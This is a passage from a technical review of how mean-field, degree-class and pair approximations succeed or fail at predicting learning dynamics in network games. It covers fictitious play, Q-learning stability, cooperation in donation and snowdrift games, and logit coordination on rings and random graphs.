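where f(μ̄) is the softmax response to the mean beliefs about the neighbouring populations. A theorem by Horst Thieme connects the two. If the limiting equation always converges to one of several isolated rest points, and no chain of paths between those points forms a loop, then the original equation converges to one of them as well. The rest points are quantal response equilibria, in which every population's strategy is a softmax response to its neighbours' strategies.

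For fictitious play, Hu, Soh and Piliouras prove convergence to a unique quantal response equilibrium in weighted zero-sum games, where the populations' payoffs, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight, add up to zero. In coordination games, they prove convergence to the set of quantal response equilibria if the network consists of one or more separate stars. For regret matching, Hu, Hu and colleagues prove convergence to a unique equilibrium in weighted zero-sum games and to a connected set of equilibria in weighted potential games, where a single function reflects every player's gain from changing strategy.

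Simulations matched these results. Hu, Hu and colleagues ran six games between two populations of 100 agents, with 50 runs per setting, and the average strategies settled at quantal response equilibria. In a battle of the sexes, where each population prefers a different convention, everyone in a population had the same regrets by step 14. They also ran the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors on small-world networks of populations, where a larger initial variance took longer to disappear. Hu, Soh and Piliouras simulated matching pennies on a line of five populations of 1,000 agents. The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, but the middle population ended up playing heads half the time whatever its initial beliefs.

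### Temporary differences with a permanent effect

These theorems do not justify using a single representative agent from the start. In a stag hunt simulated by Hu, Soh and Piliouras, differences in belief that later vanished determined which equilibrium two populations reached. Two stag hunters get 4 each, and two hare hunters get 1 each. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. If an agent believes that an opponent hunts stag with probability m, its expected payoff from hunting stag minus that from hunting hare is 3m − 1. Both populations started with a mean belief of 0.3, with β = 10 and w = 10.

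If all agents hold this belief, 27% of them hunt stag at first. This is less than they expected, so the belief falls and they settle on hunting hare. When the standard deviation of initial beliefs was about 0.02, the initial share was 29% and the agents still settled on hare. When it was 0.1, the share was about 37%, the average belief rose, and both populations ended up hunting stag. The tipping point for identical agents is a belief of about 0.306, so the average belief had to rise only slightly to pass it before the differences between agents faded.

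The curvature term has the right sign here but is far too large. The full second-order formula gives an initial share of 68%. For this comparison, Hu, Soh and Piliouras solved the continuity equation numerically, and its predictions matched the simulations. However, they used the closed mean equation to map which starting beliefs lead to which equilibrium. As published, that equation also omits the covariance between an agent's beliefs about two actions of the same population, even though these beliefs must add up to 1. In this game, the omitted part is four ninths of the curvature term, so their map is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

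They conclude that differences between agents help to select the better equilibrium, but this depends on the game. They describe hare as the risk-dominant choice, the safer one when the opponent is unpredictable. By the usual definition, stag is risk-dominant, because against an opponent who plays each action half the time, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 1.5. Spread-out beliefs favour stag because they pull the share choosing stag towards one half, which is above the share at which stag becomes the better reply.

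In the stag hunt in Hu, Hu and colleagues, by contrast, two stag hunters earn 10 each and two hare hunters earn 5 each, but stag is the better reply only when more than two thirds of opponents hunt it. If fictitious players with β = 5 played this game with a mean belief of 0.7 in stag, the mathematics would mirror the previous example. Identical agents would settle on stag, but agents whose beliefs had a standard deviation of 0.1 would settle on hare, the worse equilibrium.

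### A vertex that stands for a population

Both theorems require the infinite population at each vertex. An agent meets random members of the neighbouring populations and learns from their average behaviour, so two particular agents never build up a shared history. The model therefore assumes that individual neighbours are uncorrelated. Simulations that use the same random matching cannot show whether this assumption is safe on a fixed network of individuals.

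Agents also become alike only within a population. Members of one population share the same neighbours and receive the same feedback, while another population may have different neighbours and learn a different strategy. *The Best of Both Worlds in Network Population Games*, the conference version of the fictitious-play paper, distinguishes consensus within populations from equilibrium between them. The results support using one representative agent per vertex, which corresponds to the individual-level mean field, but not one for the whole graph. If each population has only one agent, the variance within it is zero from the start and the theorem is trivial.

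Both papers contrast their results with Q-learning, under which they report that differences between agents generally persist. In the version of Q-learning that Wang and colleagues use, agents rarely correct their estimates for actions they rarely play, and random payoffs keep creating new differences because the learning rate is constant. Agents that use Q-values can still become alike if they update every action in every round from its expected payoff. The gap between the Q-values of two such agents with the same neighbours is then multiplied by 1 − α each round. On a network, differences between these agents persist because their neighbours differ.

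### Q-learning with one equation per agent

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, study this version of Q-learning and keep a separate strategy for every agent. If xᵢ(a) is agent i's probability of playing a, its continuous-time equation is

dxᵢ(a)/dt = xᵢ(a) {uᵢ(a) − Σ_b xᵢ(b)uᵢ(b) + (1/β) Σ_b xᵢ(b) ln[xᵢ(b)/xᵢ(a)]}.

In these individual-level equations, uᵢ(a) is the expected payoff against the neighbours' current strategies, summed over neighbours. The first two terms in the braces favour actions with a higher payoff than the agent's average. The last term pushes the strategy back towards uniform choice, and its strength, 1/β, is the exploration rate.

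If every link carries the same game, Hussain and colleagues prove that the strategies converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium from any start when

1/β > ½ κΛ.

The number κ measures how far the interests of two linked players coincide, and is zero in a zero-sum game. The number Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of linked agents and a 0 for every other pair. For 101 agents, Λ takes these values:

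| Network | Mean degree | Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 |
| Star | 1.98 | 10 |
| Complete | 100 | 100 |

Using a representative agent with the mean degree would give almost the same result for the ring and the star, although learning on the star may need five times as much exploration to converge. In simulations of two games prone to cycles and chaos, the exploration needed for convergence stayed constant on the ring as the number of agents grew, but rose linearly on the complete graph and more slowly on the star.

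Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extend the analysis to random networks. In an Erdős–Rényi graph where each pair of agents is linked with probability p, the expected degree is d̄ = (N − 1)p. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

Λ ≤ d̄ + √[2d̄(1 − p) ln(2N/ε)] + ⅔ ln(2N/ε).

At an expected degree of 10 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 29 for 200 agents and 35 for 20,000, so it depends little on the number of agents if the expected degree stays the same. The paper's lemma requires an exploration rate above κΛ, twice the earlier threshold, but its main theorems as printed omit κ.

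The experiments ran the algorithm for 4,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.1. One of the games was a version of rock-paper-scissors with κ = 0.2. With p = 0.05, an exploration rate below 2 was enough for learning to converge with more than 150 agents, while with p = 0.75, learning could fail to converge with only 25. The larger population has the lower expected degree, about 7 compared with 18. These results are consistent with the lemma, which guarantees convergence at exploration rates above roughly 1.7 in the sparse case and 3.7 in the dense one.

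Different parts of the same network can also behave differently. Leonte and colleagues simulated 200 agents in five communities with different densities of internal links, and ran the game 1,024 times. Strategies varied less over the last 300 rounds in sparse communities than in dense ones, and the sparse communities settled at lower exploration rates. A single representative either settles or does not, so it cannot reproduce a population in which some communities settle and others keep changing.

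It can also miss an instability altogether. With averaged payoffs, identical agents stay identical under the individual-level equations, but a slight difference between them may grow. Take the game from the previous section in which each action pays the share of players who choose the other one, and put it on a graph with two sides and links only between them. If all agents on a side behave alike, the logit equations are

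dp₀/dt = σ(β(1 − 2p₁)) − p₀

dp₁/dt = σ(β(1 − 2p₀)) − p₁.

As in the well-mixed population, the single representative agent ends up playing A half the time. If one side starts slightly above one half and the other equally far below, the difference between them at first grows at rate β/2 − 1, so the state where everyone plays A half the time is unstable for β above 2. At β = 5, one side ends up playing A 99.3% of the time and the other 0.7%. The representative agent still predicts the correct population share, but it predicts a payoff of 0.5 when the agents earn about 0.99.

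An equation for one agent can keep more of this behaviour if it is not a simple average. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) derives such an equation for Q-learners with random payoffs on a network where everyone has d neighbours. The equation has a memory term, proportional to d, for how the agent's past behaviour affects it later through its neighbours, and a random term, proportional to √d, for the variety of payoffs. The derivation is exact only as the number of actions goes to infinity. In this limit, stability depends on d but not on the total number of agents.

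### One representative per degree or community

Between one equation for everyone and one for each agent, we can group similar agents and give each group a representative. In a degree-class mean field, a group contains all agents with the same number of neighbours. If links form without regard to degree, a random neighbour has degree k with probability kP(k)/d̄, where P(k) is the share of agents with degree k and d̄ is the mean degree. Every group then faces the same expected share of neighbours playing A,

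y = Σ_k kP(k)x_k / d̄,

where x_k is the probability that an agent of degree k plays A.

In the coordination game from the first section with summed payoffs and β = 0.5, suppose half the agents have 2 neighbours, half have 20, and half of all neighbours currently play A. Agents with 2 neighbours then choose A with probability 0.38 and those with 20 choose it with probability 0.007, which averages to 0.19. A representative agent with the mean degree of 11 chooses A with probability 0.06. If everyone makes these choices, only 4% of neighbours play A, because most links lead to agents with 20 neighbours. With averaged payoffs, grouping agents by degree helps only if agents of different degrees start differently or have different surroundings.

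A block mean field uses one representative per community and the expected number of links between communities. Consider two communities of 100 agents, with link probabilities of 0.3 inside one, 0.05 inside the other and 0.01 between them. The expected numbers of links form the matrix

[29.7 1; 1 4.95],

whose largest eigenvalue is about 30, close to Λ for the full network. The mean degree is only 18, so a single representative would put the exploration threshold about 40% too low. Two equations are enough to correct this.

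Grouping works when the differences inside each group are small. The total variance V is the variance between group averages plus the average variance within groups. Using a separate representative for each group accounts for the variance between groups, leaving an error of about half the curvature times the average variance within groups.

The groups must also reflect the differences between agents that affect the dynamics. Every agent on Sridhar and Kar's ring has the same degree, so a degree-class model reduces to a single representative agent and still fails for the clustered start. One would have to group agents by their position on the ring and regroup them as the boundary between A and B moves.

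Even well-chosen groups don't account for correlation between neighbours. The equations that Gleeson and colleagues tested on the US power grid already grouped nodes by degree, and they were still inaccurate.

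## Imitation in social dilemmas: correlations that reverse the prediction

In some games, neglecting the correlation between neighbours reverses the prediction. The clearest example is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour to give that neighbour a benefit b > c. A defector pays nothing but still receives b from each cooperating neighbour. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected, yet each agent saves c per neighbour by defecting, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

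With averaged payoffs, an agent with a share y of cooperating neighbours earns by − c if it cooperates and by if it defects. The representative-agent equation gives every agent the same y, so cooperators always earn c less. Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, writes out the resulting equation for the share x of cooperators:

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

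The benefit has dropped out of the equation, so cooperation dies out even if b is a thousand times c.

### A clustered population

Suppose that half the agents still cooperate, but are now arranged so that 70% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with 30% of a defector's. Cooperators then earn 0.7b − c on average and defectors earn 0.3b, so cooperators do better if b/c is above 2.5.

On a graph where every node has the same degree, the difference between the two percentages is the correlation ρ between linked agents, here 0.4. Cooperators earn more on average whenever b/c exceeds 1/ρ. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, describe this as the typical way out of the dilemma, which requires cooperators to meet one another more often than they would by chance.

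The correlation matters because imitators compare their payoffs with those of other agents, who have different neighbours. An agent using logit choice compares its own two actions against the same neighbours, so the payoff from cooperating is always lower by c. It therefore cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(βc)) on any graph.

The example does not explain where the 70% and 30% come from. It also compares population averages, whereas an imitator sees only a few agents. The pair approximation addresses both problems.

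### Following links as well as agents

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) uses a pair approximation to study the death-birth rule on graphs where every agent has d neighbours. In this version, a random agent at each step copies a neighbour with probability proportional to that neighbour's fitness. An agent's fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection and the payoff is summed over the agent's neighbours. Under weak selection, w is close to zero and payoffs influence copying only slightly.

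The approximation follows two quantities. One is the share x of cooperators, and the other is q(C|C), the probability that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates. The corresponding probability for a defector, q(C|D), follows from them, because the number of links between cooperators and defectors is the same from either end:

m = x[1 − q(C|C)] = (1 − x) q(C|D).

Here m is the probability that a random agent cooperates and a random neighbour of that agent defects. Two variables replace the 2ᴺ probabilities of the exact description.

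Links change when agents change, and how they change depends on groups of three. If a defector copies one cooperating neighbour, we need to know how many of its other neighbours cooperate. The closure assumes that these others are independent of the copied neighbour once we know the action of the agent between them. For a chain of three agents playing X, Y and Z, this means

P(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y) P(Y, Z) / P(Y).

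The assumption suits a tree, where the agent in the middle is the only connection between the two ends.

Consider first what happens to the links when w is zero and agents copy neighbours at random. A defector who copies a cooperator gains one link between cooperators with the agent it copied, plus (d − 1)q(C|D) on average with its other neighbours. A cooperator who copies a defector loses (d − 1)q(C|C) such links. Both events have probability m, so the expected change per update is

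m [1 + (d − 1)(q(C|D) − q(C|C))].

This is zero when

q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(d − 1).

Copying produces a correlation of 1/(d − 1) even when payoffs play no role. With four neighbours and half the population cooperating, two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one third of a defector's.

The share of cooperators, x, changes only because of payoffs, at a rate proportional to w. Under weak selection, the correlation between neighbours therefore settles long before x has moved much, so we can treat it as fixed at 1/(d − 1) while x changes. This separation of fast and slow dynamics reduces the two equations to one.

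For the slow equation, suppose a cooperator and a defector are both neighbours of the agent who is about to copy someone. Each also has d − 1 other neighbours. The cooperator receives b from (d − 1)q(C|C) of them and pays c a total of d times. The defector receives b from (d − 1)q(C|D) of them. Whatever the updating agent itself gives, it gives to both, so it cancels. Since (d − 1) times the difference in probabilities is 1, the cooperator has exactly one more cooperating neighbour on average, and its payoff is higher by

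b − dc.

If each agent updates once per unit of time on average, the slow equation is

dx/dt = w (b − dc) m = w [(d − 2)/(d − 1)] (b − dc) x(1 − x).

Cooperation spreads if b/c > d, which is known in the literature as the rule b/c > k because Ohtsuki and colleagues write k for the degree. Setting the correlation to zero in the same equations gives −w(d − 1)c x(1 − x), which is negative for any benefit. With d = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, the coefficient of wx(1 − x) is +0.67 with the correlation and −3 without it.

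Comparing average payoffs across the whole population would have given a slightly different answer. With a correlation of 1/(d − 1), cooperators earn more than defectors on average once b/c exceeds d − 1. At degree 4 and b/c = 3.5, cooperators earn more on average but still decline, because the agents who compete to be copied are not a random sample of the population.

Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that their result resembles Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favours helping a relative if b/c exceeds 1 divided by the relatedness between the two. Here 1/d takes the place of relatedness.

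### Forms of imitation that give a different rule

The result depends on details of the copying process that don't affect the representative-agent equation. If the updating agent also counts its own payoff and may keep its action, the threshold rises to d + 2. Defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators next to them, so they are less likely to switch. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that this rule is equivalent to death-birth updating on a network where each agent is also its own neighbour.

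Under birth-death updating, an agent is chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, and its action replaces that of a random neighbour. The competitors are now a cooperator and a defector linked to each other. Among their other d − 1 neighbours, the cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same total benefit, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by dc. Weak selection thus never favours cooperation, although the correlation is the same as before.

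The same arithmetic applies to the imitation rule in the first section, in which an agent compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour. The two agents being compared are again linked, so for small β cooperation declines whatever the value of b.

Agents may also copy people they don't play with. Following earlier work by Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli, *Cooperation in Networks Where the Learning Environment Differs from the Interaction Environment* extends the pair approximation to agents who learn from a random partner in the game with some probability and otherwise from someone in a separate network. If half of all copying is from random strangers and d is 4, a simplified calculation that balances gained and lost links gives a correlation of 0.13 instead of 0.33. Copying a stranger breaks up clusters because it puts an action next to neighbours who had no part in spreading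 it.

### A test against exact thresholds

Every run in a finite population ends in agreement, so Ohtsuki and colleagues ask whether a single cooperator in a random position takes over with a probability above 1/N, the probability for an action that doesn't affect payoffs. They ran a million simulations per setting with w = 0.01, on rings, lattices, random graphs and scale-free networks of 100 and 500 agents. The rule b/c > d fitted the results well, but it appeared to be necessary and not quite sufficient. The discrepancy was smaller with 500 agents and larger on irregular graphs of mean degree 10.

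Chen later proved the rule for regular graphs under weak selection and found the correction for finite N. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for any graph. The method traces influence backwards, as Keliger and Ráth do to bound the covariance. When w is zero, each agent copies its action from a random neighbour, who copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so the ancestry of an action is a random walk on the graph. Two agents must play the same action if their walks have met.

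Let τᵢⱼ be the expected number of steps until the walks from i and j meet, when one of the two walkers, chosen at random, moves at each step. These times solve a system of N(N − 1)/2 linear equations, or 4,950 for 100 agents. Let tₙ be the average of τ between the two ends of a random walk of n steps. Weak selection favours cooperation if

−c t₂ + b(t₃ − t₁) > 0.

The condition compares a cooperator with an agent two steps away, since the two compete to be copied by a common neighbour. If t₃ is larger than t₁, the threshold for b/c is t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

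On a graph where every agent has d neighbours, the times have a simple form: t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N − 3 + N/d. The threshold is therefore

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/d − 2).

For N = 100 and d = 4, the three times are 99, 98 and 122, so the exact threshold is 98/23, or about 4.26. The pair approximation gives 4, and the representative-agent equation gives no threshold. When agents count their own payoff, Chen's formula gives an exact threshold of 6.56, and the pair approximation gives 6.

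| Degree | Pair approximation | Exact, N = 100 | Exact, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.26 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.25 | 10.38 |
| 20 | 20 | 32.67 | 21.65 |

Here the error of the pair approximation grows with the degree, whereas the error of the individual-level mean field in the contact model shrinks. The pair approximation assumes that N is much larger than d. Once an agent is linked to half the population or more, weak selection can't favour cooperation, however large the benefit, but the rule still gives a finite threshold.

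When selection is weak, crossing the threshold changes a cooperator's chance of taking over only slightly. With N = 100, d = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01, Chen's first-order formula gives a single cooperator a 1.34% chance, and the pair approximation gives 1.5%, compared with 1% for an action with no effect on payoffs. If a random half of the agents start as cooperators, the chance that cooperation takes over is about 59% by Chen's formula and 62.5% by the pair approximation.

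The exact threshold on regular graphs doesn't depend on triangles or other cycles. A square lattice and a random regular graph with the same N and d have the same threshold, because the formula uses only the probability that a two-step walk returns to its start, which is always 1/d. The rule's success on lattices is therefore weak evidence that the pair approximation describes their clusters correctly.

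The threshold depends on where the cooperators start. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* considers eight agents with four neighbours each. The formula's denominator is zero when there is a single cooperator, so selection can't favour it. The paper finds finite thresholds for several other starting arrangements on the same graph.

### Graphs with unequal degrees or unequal links

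The exact method also shows that the threshold can be far from the mean degree. On a large star, the mean degree is close to 2, but selection never favours cooperation. Random walks on a star alternate between the hub and the leaves, so a walk of one or three steps always has the hub at one end and a leaf at the other. This makes t₃ equal to t₁, so the threshold is infinite. If we join two large stars at their hubs, the threshold drops to 2.5. If we join the hubs of many large stars to each other, it drops to 1.5, which is below the mean degree.

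Allen and colleagues computed thresholds for 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 agents. Cooperation was possible on 71% of them, always with a threshold above the mean degree. The mean degree of neighbours predicted the threshold reasonably well on many graphs, but thresholds varied considerably among graphs with the same value. Even the full list of degrees doesn't determine the threshold, since some graphs of six agents have the same list and different thresholds.

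Strong ties help cooperation. Suppose each agent in a large population has one close partner with a link of weight 10 and four others with links of weight 1, and that these weights apply to both payoffs and copying. The threshold is 196/104, or about 1.9, although everyone has five neighbours. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, generalise this to an "effective degree" for all graphs on which every agent's link weights have the same total.

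### When correlation works against cooperation

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each gains b if someone clears the road. Clearing it costs c, which they share if both shovel. A cooperator earns b − c/2 against another cooperator and b − c against a defector. A defector earns b against a cooperator and nothing against another defector. Since b is larger than c, each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of the other, unlike in the donation game.

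If both kinds of agent have a share y of cooperating neighbours, they earn the same when

y* = (b − c)/(b − c/2).

The representative-agent equation therefore settles at x = y*, with cooperators and defectors coexisting. In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli reported that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in this game, contrary to the belief that it generally helps. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004) demonstrates the contrast between the two games with lattice simulations.

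The pair approximation shows how this can happen. Suppose agents compare themselves with one random neighbour and payoffs have a weak influence. The correlation is again 1/(d − 1), and a cooperator and a defector who are linked have the same expected number of cooperating neighbours, as in the birth-death case. For each of them the share is

y = [1 + (d − 2)x]/d.

When cooperators are rare, this is well above x, because the defector in the comparison has at least one cooperating neighbour. Defecting has a higher payoff against cooperators, so cooperation declines further than in a mixed population. The population settles where y = y*, which for d = 4 means x = 2y* − ½. If y* is below ¼, cooperation dies out.

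The general formulas of Ohtsuki and colleagues give another resting point for the death-birth rule. The table compares the long-run share of cooperators for d = 4.

| b, c | Representative agent | Comparison with one neighbour | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 4, 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 7, 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 |

The correlation between neighbours is the same in the last two columns, but in the first two rows it lowers cooperation under one rule and raises it under the other. To correct a mean-field prediction, we therefore need to know both the sign of the correlation and whose payoffs an agent compares.

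These values hold only for weak selection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, weak selection with comparisons between linked agents always favours defection. But the lattice simulations on EvoLudo, Hauert's tutorial site, show cooperators surviving in compact clusters when the cost is small enough relative to the benefit. Payoffs shape these clusters, so the correlation from random copying no longer describes them.

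### Where the pair approximation breaks down

The ring is the extreme case of low degree. With d = 2, the approximation sets the correlation to 1/(2 − 1) = 1, so neighbours never differ and the slow equation predicts no change. Ohtsuki and colleagues had to calculate the ring separately, and found that b/c > 2 is correct there.

The trouble is that the links on a ring never settle. Under random copying, blocks of agents who agree keep growing, and they do so slowly. If each agent starts with either action with equal probability, the exact share of links between unlike agents is

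½ exp(−2t) [I₀(2t) + I₁(2t)],

where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions. In the pair approximation, the share is 1/(2 + 2t).

| Time | Exact share of unlike links | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.262 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.005 |

The approximation is good at first but too low by a factor of nearly six at t = 100. It treats the boundaries between blocks as if they met at random, whereas each boundary has to wander along the ring until it reaches the next one. On a large square lattice, blocks also keep growing, though much more slowly than on the ring, while the approximation keeps the correlation at 1/3. Because the blocks keep growing, no fast variable settles before the share of cooperators changes.

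Simulations also show that the pair approximation is less accurate on irregular networks. In *q-deformed evolutionary dynamics in simple matrix games*, Kitching and Galla (2024) studied agents who consult several random neighbours and consider switching only if all of them play the other action. The payoffs always favoured action A. On regular graphs with 10,000 agents, the pair approximation closely matched the average of 100 runs. On Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs, it correctly predicted that A would take over when agents consulted one or two neighbours, but it underestimated how quickly this would happen, especially at low mean degree.

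Part of that error may come from averaging over agents. Kitching and Galla track a single share of unlike links for the whole network, so a hub and an agent with two neighbours get the same conditional probabilities.

### Payoffs that depend on several neighbours at once

In the donation game, benefits add up, so average payoffs depend only on how often each pair of actions occurs between neighbours. In other games, they depend on the full distribution of actions in a neighbourhood. The pair approximation estimates this distribution by assuming that neighbours cooperate independently, with probability q(C|C) around a cooperator and q(C|D) around a defector.

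The joint project from the section on Q-learning needs three cooperators among four neighbours. If half the population cooperates and neighbours are independent, it succeeds with probability 0.31. Random copying makes neighbours correlated, and the pair approximation then gives a probability of 0.59 around a cooperator and 0.11 around a defector. Both figures depend on the approximation's closure, and if an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other, they are likely to agree more often than the closure assumes.

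In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) extended the death-birth analysis to such games. They derived an exact condition for rings and a pair approximation for regular graphs of degree three and above. The approximation suggests that, for a large class of games, graphs promote cooperation more than unstructured populations do. Their simulations agreed with the approximation on random regular graphs, which have few short cycles, but differed from it systematically on some other graphs.

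### Pair approximation for Q-learning

In Q-learning, an agent's state is a list of Q-values rather than one of two actions, so a pair approximation has to follow the joint distribution of two such lists. *A Pair-Approximation Method for Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Stochastic Games* (Chu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for large populations of agents who learn only from immediate payoffs. In a stochastic game, the payoffs depend on the state of the game, which changes in response to the players' actions.

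Geng, Barfuss and Chen, in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, extended the approach in 2026 to agents who also value future payoffs. Each link has its own state s, and an agent keeps a Q-value for each action in each state. Two partners might be in a rich state while one of them is in a poor state with someone else. The expected change in a Q-value per round is

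α [1 − (1 − p(s|Q))^d] π(s, a) δ̄(s, a).

Here p(s|Q) is the share of games in state s among those played by agents with Q-values Q, and π(s, a) is the agent's probability of choosing a in that state. δ̄(s, a) is the average gap between what the agent receives, including discounted future payoffs, and its current estimate. The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the agent's d links is in state s. If 30% of links are in that state and d is 4, the agent can update its estimates for the state in about 76% of rounds.

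The average gap depends on the neighbour's Q-values, whose distribution depends on the neighbour's neighbours, and so on. Geng and colleagues end this chain by assuming that, given the neighbour's Q-values, the agent's own Q-values are independent of those of agents further away. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they also include random fluctuations.

For a small learning rate, they find that the link states quickly reach a stationary distribution while the Q-values change slowly. A reduced equation for the Q-values alone accurately describes their simulations and predicts that cooperation emerges in social dilemmas. The fast variable here is the condition of the games that neighbours play, whereas in the separation of timescales behind b/c > d it is the correlation between neighbours' actions.

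The distinction matters when a paper uses slow learning to justify a pair approximation. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) does this for Q-learners that each have four neighbours and receive rewards that also reflect reputation. Its justification is that a learning rate of 0.1 makes Q-values change slowly relative to the pattern of actions. Links are counted in the same way as for imitators. If an agent with k cooperating neighbours switches to defection, the population loses k links between cooperators and gains 4 − k links between defectors.

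But in ordinary Q-learning, any lasting correlation between neighbours is in the Q-values, which change more slowly than the actions, so fast changes in actions can't produce it the way copying does. Reputation may also produce correlation, because it makes present rewards depend on past actions. A learning rate of 0.1 isn't especially slow either, since an agent closes half the gap between its estimate and a steady payoff after about seven plays of the action.

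## Coordination games: wrong equilibria and wrong waiting times

Under logit choice, unlike imitation, every agent always has at least a small chance of choosing each action, so a population eventually leaves any convention it has settled on. The error bounds for the population's path cover only a fixed period. Over longer times in a coordination game, a mean-field equation can predict conventions that don't last, or predict that a population will stay forever in a convention it would soon abandon.

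### The long-run distribution of logit choice

In the simplest coordination game, an agent's payoff is the number of neighbours who play the same action. Agents revise their actions one at a time by logit choice. Let M(x) be the number of matching links in configuration x, where a link matches if the two agents it joins play the same action.

Suppose agent i has d neighbours and currently matches k of them. Switching would match the other d − k. Call the configuration after the switch x′. If i revises in x, it moves to x′ with probability

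exp(β(d − k)) / [exp(βk) + exp(β(d − k))],

and if it revises in x′, it moves back with probability

exp(βk) / [exp(βk) + exp(β(d − k))].

The switch changes the number of matching links by d − 2k. If the probability of each configuration is

μ(x) = exp(βM(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, then μ(x) times the first expression equals μ(x′) times the second. Moves between x and x′ therefore balance exactly. This holds for every pair of configurations that differ in one agent's action, so μ never changes once the population has reached it. Since logit choice can lead from any configuration to any other, μ is the only long-run distribution. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, present this derivation, which follows Blume's work of the early 1990s. In physics the same distribution is called the Ising model, after a model of magnets.

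The formula holds on any graph if payoffs are summed over neighbours, but if they are averaged, it requires all agents to have the same degree. Blume and Durlauf show this with three agents in a line, where each end agent gives its only neighbour twice the weight that the neighbour gives it. Two routes between the same pair of configurations then imply different ratios of the configurations' probabilities. A long-run distribution still exists, but the formula no longer describes it.

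### A ring has no lasting convention

Write +1 for action A and −1 for B, and let m be the population average, so that the share playing A is (1 + m)/2. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the representative-agent equation for this game is

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m.

For β up to 1, the only rest point is m = 0. Above 1, that point becomes unstable and two stable rest points appear. At β = 2 they are m = ±0.96, so the equation predicts that about 98% of the population will play one action and keep playing it.

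The exact distribution is quite different. Each matching link multiplies the probability of a configuration by exp(β), so on a large ring the links match or mismatch almost independently, with odds of exp(β) to 1 in favour of a match. The correlation between neighbours is the probability of a match minus that of a mismatch, which is tanh(β/2). At β = 2 it is 0.76, and 88% of links match. But an unbroken block of agents with the same action averages only about eight members, and the correlation between agents ten places apart is 0.07. With 10,000 agents, the share playing A averages one half, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. *The Exact Solution of Spatial Logit Response Games* (Konno and Ioannides, 2018) derives the correlations for general payoffs in two-action games on a ring, and points out that the mean-field equation gives several equilibria where the exact solution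 has one.

A long-run average of zero does not rule out lasting conventions, because symmetry makes the average zero on every finite graph. On a large complete graph with strong enough responses, the zero comes from averaging two opposite conventions, and even splits are rare. On a large ring, the population is close to evenly split at nearly all times.

We can also follow the ring exactly over time. If a revising agent's neighbours both play A, its expected action is tanh β. If both play B, it is −tanh β, and if they differ, it is zero. In every case this is tanh β times the average of the two neighbours, so

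dm/dt = −(1 − tanh β) m.

At β = 2, if everyone starts by playing A, the share playing A falls to 75% after 19 units of time and to about 51% after 100. At β = 5, the fall to 75% takes about 7,600 units. The convention can thus last a long time when β is high, but a larger population doesn't make it last longer.

The error in the mean-field equation here comes from putting an expected share into a curved rule, as in the first section, and, surprisingly, not from neglecting the covariance between neighbours. The exact equation contains only averages, and we would get the same one by assuming that an agent's two neighbours are independent and averaging the logit rule over the four possible pairs of actions. This assumption would give the right path for the average, though it would put the correlation at zero instead of 0.76.

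Writing one equation per agent does not help on a ring, because agents who start alike stay alike. On other graphs, these equations can add further false conventions. Blume and Durlauf consider five agents in a line with averaged payoffs. At β = 5.7 in the notation used here, the equations have a stable rest point at which the agent at one end plays A less than 1% of the time and the agent at the other end plays it more than 99% of the time. In the actual process, each agent plays A half the time in the long run.

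Brock and Durlauf assume that people respond to the average behaviour they expect. In models of this kind, m = tanh(βm) is the exact condition for those expectations to be correct. It becomes an approximation when people respond to what their neighbours actually do.

### Where conventions begin on random regular graphs

When agents have more than two neighbours, lasting conventions do exist, but they require sharper choices (a larger β) than the mean-field equation predicts. For agents with d neighbours, that equation is dm/dt = tanh(βdm/2) − m, which predicts conventions once β exceeds 2/d.

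For the exact threshold, think of a random regular graph as a tree, since it has few short cycles. Along a tree, the correlation between two agents r links apart is tanh(β/2) to the power r. The number of agents at that distance is d(d − 1)^(r−1). The correlations of one agent with all the others therefore have a finite sum as long as (d − 1) tanh(β/2) is below 1. At the point where

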